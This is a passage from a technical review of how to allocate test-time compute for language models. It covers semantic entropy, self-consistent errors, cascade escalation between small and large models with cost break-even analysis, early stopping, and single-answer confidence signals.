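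*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found the same pattern when it calculated the ideal division of the budget among MATH questions for DeepSeek-V3. With an average budget of 1.2, almost every question got the minimum. With larger budgets, the extra went mainly to questions of medium difficulty.

In practice the success rates are unknown. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a small model to predict them during reinforcement learning, then reuses it to sort new problems into three groups that get different numbers of attempts. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) instead learns each problem's difficulty while sampling. Each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. If all success rates were equally likely at the start, the expected rate after k straight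 failures would be 1/(k + 2), or about 8% after ten.

### Agreement when there is no way to check

Most user questions come without a reference answer or tests. A system can still sample several answers to the same question and compare them, assuming that they will differ if the model can't answer correctly.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made well known, measures disagreement in meaning. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. A separate language model usually does the grouping, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" would form one group as answers to a question about Australia's capital. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the semantic entropy is

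H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Dividing the entropy by ln 10, its highest possible value with ten answers, gives a normalised entropy of 0.39. This score would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 1 if all ten had different meanings.

The grouping step can separate answers that agree on what was asked. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia, several answers correctly named Canberra but added different invented details. Because of these details, the answers did not imply each other, so the entropy was close to its maximum even though nearly all the answers agreed on the capital. The researchers fixed this by extracting a short final answer from each response before grouping.

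### Consistent errors

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. On the car-wash question, Qwen3-32B had a 0.7% chance of giving the right answer immediately. If it answered immediately ten times, all ten answers would be "walk" about 93% of the time, and the entropy would be 0. Ten answers to the coffee question would almost always be "walk" too. Sampling therefore can't distinguish these two prompts unless someone can check the answers.

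Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers mean the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. They tested four open models on trivia and science questions. Semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54. The low scores follow largely from the definition, since unanimous wrong answers have the lowest possible entropy. More worryingly, on the science questions, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

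A second model can help catch errors that the first model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Widely shared misconceptions may be harder to catch this way. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy.

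A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so agreement can be misleading on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The data came from students on a graduate course who did not record the exact model versions, so the figure is somewhat uncertain.

Voting over more answers can lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the most common answer in a very large sample will almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond problems for one small model and 65.7% for another. Choosing the best number of answers for each problem would have raised accuracy by up to 14 to 17 points, but rules based on agreement or entropy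 achieved almost none of that gain.

Reasoning makes a model's errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, taking eight answers to each question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8B model on 500 MATH problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But across all comparisons, the share of questions that the model got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement among the sampled answers remained a strong predictor of correctness on the MATH problems, with AUROCs of 0.92 for the smaller model and 0.94 for the larger one.

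Althoubi also shows that lucky guesses limit how well any such predictor can do on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of four-option GPQA questions correctly. If it could reliably answer 18% of the questions and picked at random on the rest, about half of its correct answers were luck, and even a predictor that perfectly identified the questions it could reliably answer would have an AUROC of only 0.735. The observed AUROC was 0.605.

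Evidence on whether stronger models repeat their errors across samples is mixed. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 got two of 77 questions from the US law school admission test wrong, and gave the same wrong answers in all five attempts. But on a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of the 28 first-answer errors and introduced no new ones, so most of those errors were not consistent.

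### Deciding when to escalate

Pishehvar and colleagues tested semantic entropy as a signal for when a cascade should escalate to a larger model. Gemma 3 1B answered each of 250 GSM8K problems ten times. If its answers differed enough, the system passed the problem to Gemma 3 12B. Otherwise, it kept the small model's most common answer.

They compared semantic entropy with the average probability that the small model gave to the words it wrote, and with the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. The table shows AUROCs for three events that might be useful to predict in a cascade.

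| Signal | Small model is wrong | Small model is wrong and large model is right | Large model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Word probabilities | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.490 |
| Number of solution steps | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy was by far the best predictor of the small model's errors, and it scored 0.863 on a separate sample of 150 problems. The number of solution steps is a demanding baseline, because a real system would need the solution to count them.

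An equally good result on arithmetic would have been misleading without that comparison, because the number of digits times the number of operations predicted errors as well as semantic entropy did. On the researchers' 96 arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while digits times operations scored 0.839 and 0.830. Both runs used the same problems and the same small model, so semantic entropy's score changed only because of sampling, and differences of less than about 0.04 mean little. Sampling ten answers per problem therefore predicted errors no better than what was visible in the question. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend always testing a signal against a simple estimate of difficulty.

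They also recommend stating which event the signal should predict. Escalating to the large model fixes an answer only if the small model is wrong and the large one is right. The small model's answers may disagree just as much on a problem that neither model can solve, so semantic entropy predicts successful escalation less well than it predicts the small model's errors. Ranking problems by their number of steps predicts it hardly better than chance, because neither model can solve the hardest ones.

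Another check is how much a perfect choice between the two models would improve accuracy over always using the large one. The gain would have been 8.8 points on GSM8K but only 2.1 points on the arithmetic problems. In a preliminary test on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, there was no question that only the small model got right. This check matters less if the aim is to save money, since a cascade that matches the large model's accuracy at a lower price is still worth having.

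The GSM8K result needs some caution. Gemma 3 12B solved only 48.4% of the problems, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 68.7% in tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues. Pishehvar and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, so some may have stopped before reaching the final result. The last number in an unfinished answer is likely to vary between attempts, which would raise the entropy. Part of the AUROC of 0.871 may therefore come from detecting unfinished answers. The positive result also comes from one dataset and one pair of models, both small and more than a year old when the paper came out.

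### The cost of ten answers

Semantic entropy requires all the small model's answers before the system can decide anything. Suppose one answer from the small model costs 1 unit, one from the large model costs γ units, and the system escalates a share r of the problems. The average cost per problem is k + rγ, compared with γ for always using the large model. The cascade is cheaper only if

k + rγ < γ, which means γ > k / (1 − r).

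With ten answers per problem and 56% of problems escalated, the cascade saves money only if the large model costs more than 10 / 0.44, or about 23, times as much per answer as the small one. The researchers estimated the ratio at 12 from the models' sizes. If one answer from the small model costs 1 unit, the cascade then costs 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per problem, 39% more than the 12 units for sending every problem to the large model. Even a cascade that almost never escalated would cost slightly more than 10 units.

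The cascade did improve accuracy, solving 52.8% of the problems, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone and 43.5% for escalating the same number at random. It beat the large model because it kept some of the small model's correct answers on problems the large model would have got wrong.

Using fewer answers changed the conclusion. In a new run with five answers per problem, the AUROC for predicting the small model's errors was 0.865, compared with 0.862 for ten and 0.791 for three. With five answers and 55% of the problems escalated, the break-even ratio is about 11, just below the actual ratio of 12. The cascade then used 11.6 units, slightly fewer than the large model, and solved 52.0% of the problems, 3.6 points more than the large model. When semantic entropy was combined with word probabilities, the system needed to escalate only 40% of the problems, so it used 9.8 units and solved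 50.8%.

These margins are small. A gain of 3.6 points is nine problems out of 250, and the researchers chose the escalation rates on the same problems they used to measure accuracy. The small model also benefited from voting over its answers, while the large model answered once.

Sampling is even more expensive when a router has several models to choose from. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probe router with one that sampled five answers from each of five options and chose between the options using agreement and cost. On MATH, the sampling router was 92.4% accurate and cost $77.88, while the probe router was 92.1% accurate and cost $12.56. On GSM8K, the sampling router was 95.8% accurate and the probe router 94.5%, but the sampling router cost about eleven times as much.

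### Stopping early

A system can avoid many of the extra answers by stopping once the first few agree. Yoon and colleagues compared several stopping rules with a fixed 40 answers per problem. Under one rule, the model generates answers one at a time and stops when more than 95% agree. For Qwen2.5-7B on 500 MATH problems, this rule needed 11.3 answers on average and was as accurate as voting over all 40. On the much harder AIME problems, it still needed 32.3 because the answers rarely agreed. Sampling one at a time can also be slower than generating a fixed number of answers in parallel.

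Stopping rules do not keep total compute within a set budget. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) instead divides a fixed number of answers among the questions, using disagreement among the votes to decide which questions need more. Across five open models and five reasoning tasks, this was more accurate on average than giving every question the same number. Most of the gain came with small budgets of about four to eight answers per question. Neither approach can correct errors that the model makes consistently, because the answers agree from the start.

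### Signals from a single attempt

A cascade that judges only one answer has a much lower break-even point. With k = 1 and 56% of problems escalated, it breaks even when the large model costs 2.3 times as much as the small one. However, the signals from one answer are less reliable.

Obtaining the probability that a model gives to its own words takes no extra computation, but what that probability indicates about correctness changes with the task. In the Cisco experiments, it predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.647 on GSM8K but only 0.43 on arithmetic, where the model tended to give wrong answers slightly higher probabilities than right ones. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that harder problems lead to longer answers with more predictable filler, which raises the average probability. In Althoubi's experiments, when combined with other signals, a higher probability for the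 final answer indicated success for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and error with reasoning on.

Length is often more useful, since longer answers are more likely to be wrong. Althoubi found AUROCs for length between 0.76 and 0.97 on open-ended maths, but only between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" seemed predictive only because longer answers contain more of them. After adjusting for length, the AUROC of these counts for one model fell from 0.81 to 0.47.

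Answer length is an imperfect sign of how hard a problem is for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer answers to problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A cascade that escalated every long answer would therefore pay for a stronger model on some problems that the first model had already solved.

Predicting errors also doesn't guarantee better answers. Althoubi weighted votes by confidence signals in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote, mainly because weighting almost never changed the winning answer.

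*Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) estimates difficulty from the plausibility of wrong answers. Llama 3.3 lists up to 20 wrong answers to a question and rates how plausible each one is. The method lowers the ratings of very well-known names, converts the ratings into shares that add up to 1, and uses the normalised entropy of the shares as a score, with higher scores suggesting harder questions. For example, three wrong answers with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.58, while three equally plausible ones give a score of 1.

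The researchers grouped questions from four datasets by how many of ten models answered them correctly, then compared each group's average score with that number. The rank correlations were between −0.62 and −0.96, much stronger than when they asked Llama to rate difficulty directly (−0.11 to −0.43). Averaging within each group hides most of the variation between individual questions, so the method may be much less useful for deciding how to handle a single prompt. By default the method needs the correct answer, although the researchers report that it still works without one.

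Among sampling methods, using unfinished answers might take the least compute. Pishehvar and colleagues propose comparing the first few words of several attempts, or measuring the model's uncertainty at the first point where the attempts could diverge, but they have not tested either idea. If each beginning took a tenth of the compute of a full answer, ten of them would take as much as one attempt. But short beginnings may provide little information about long tasks. In the web-search experiments described earlier, agents' stated confidence halfway through a task predicted success with an average AUROC of at most 0.60.
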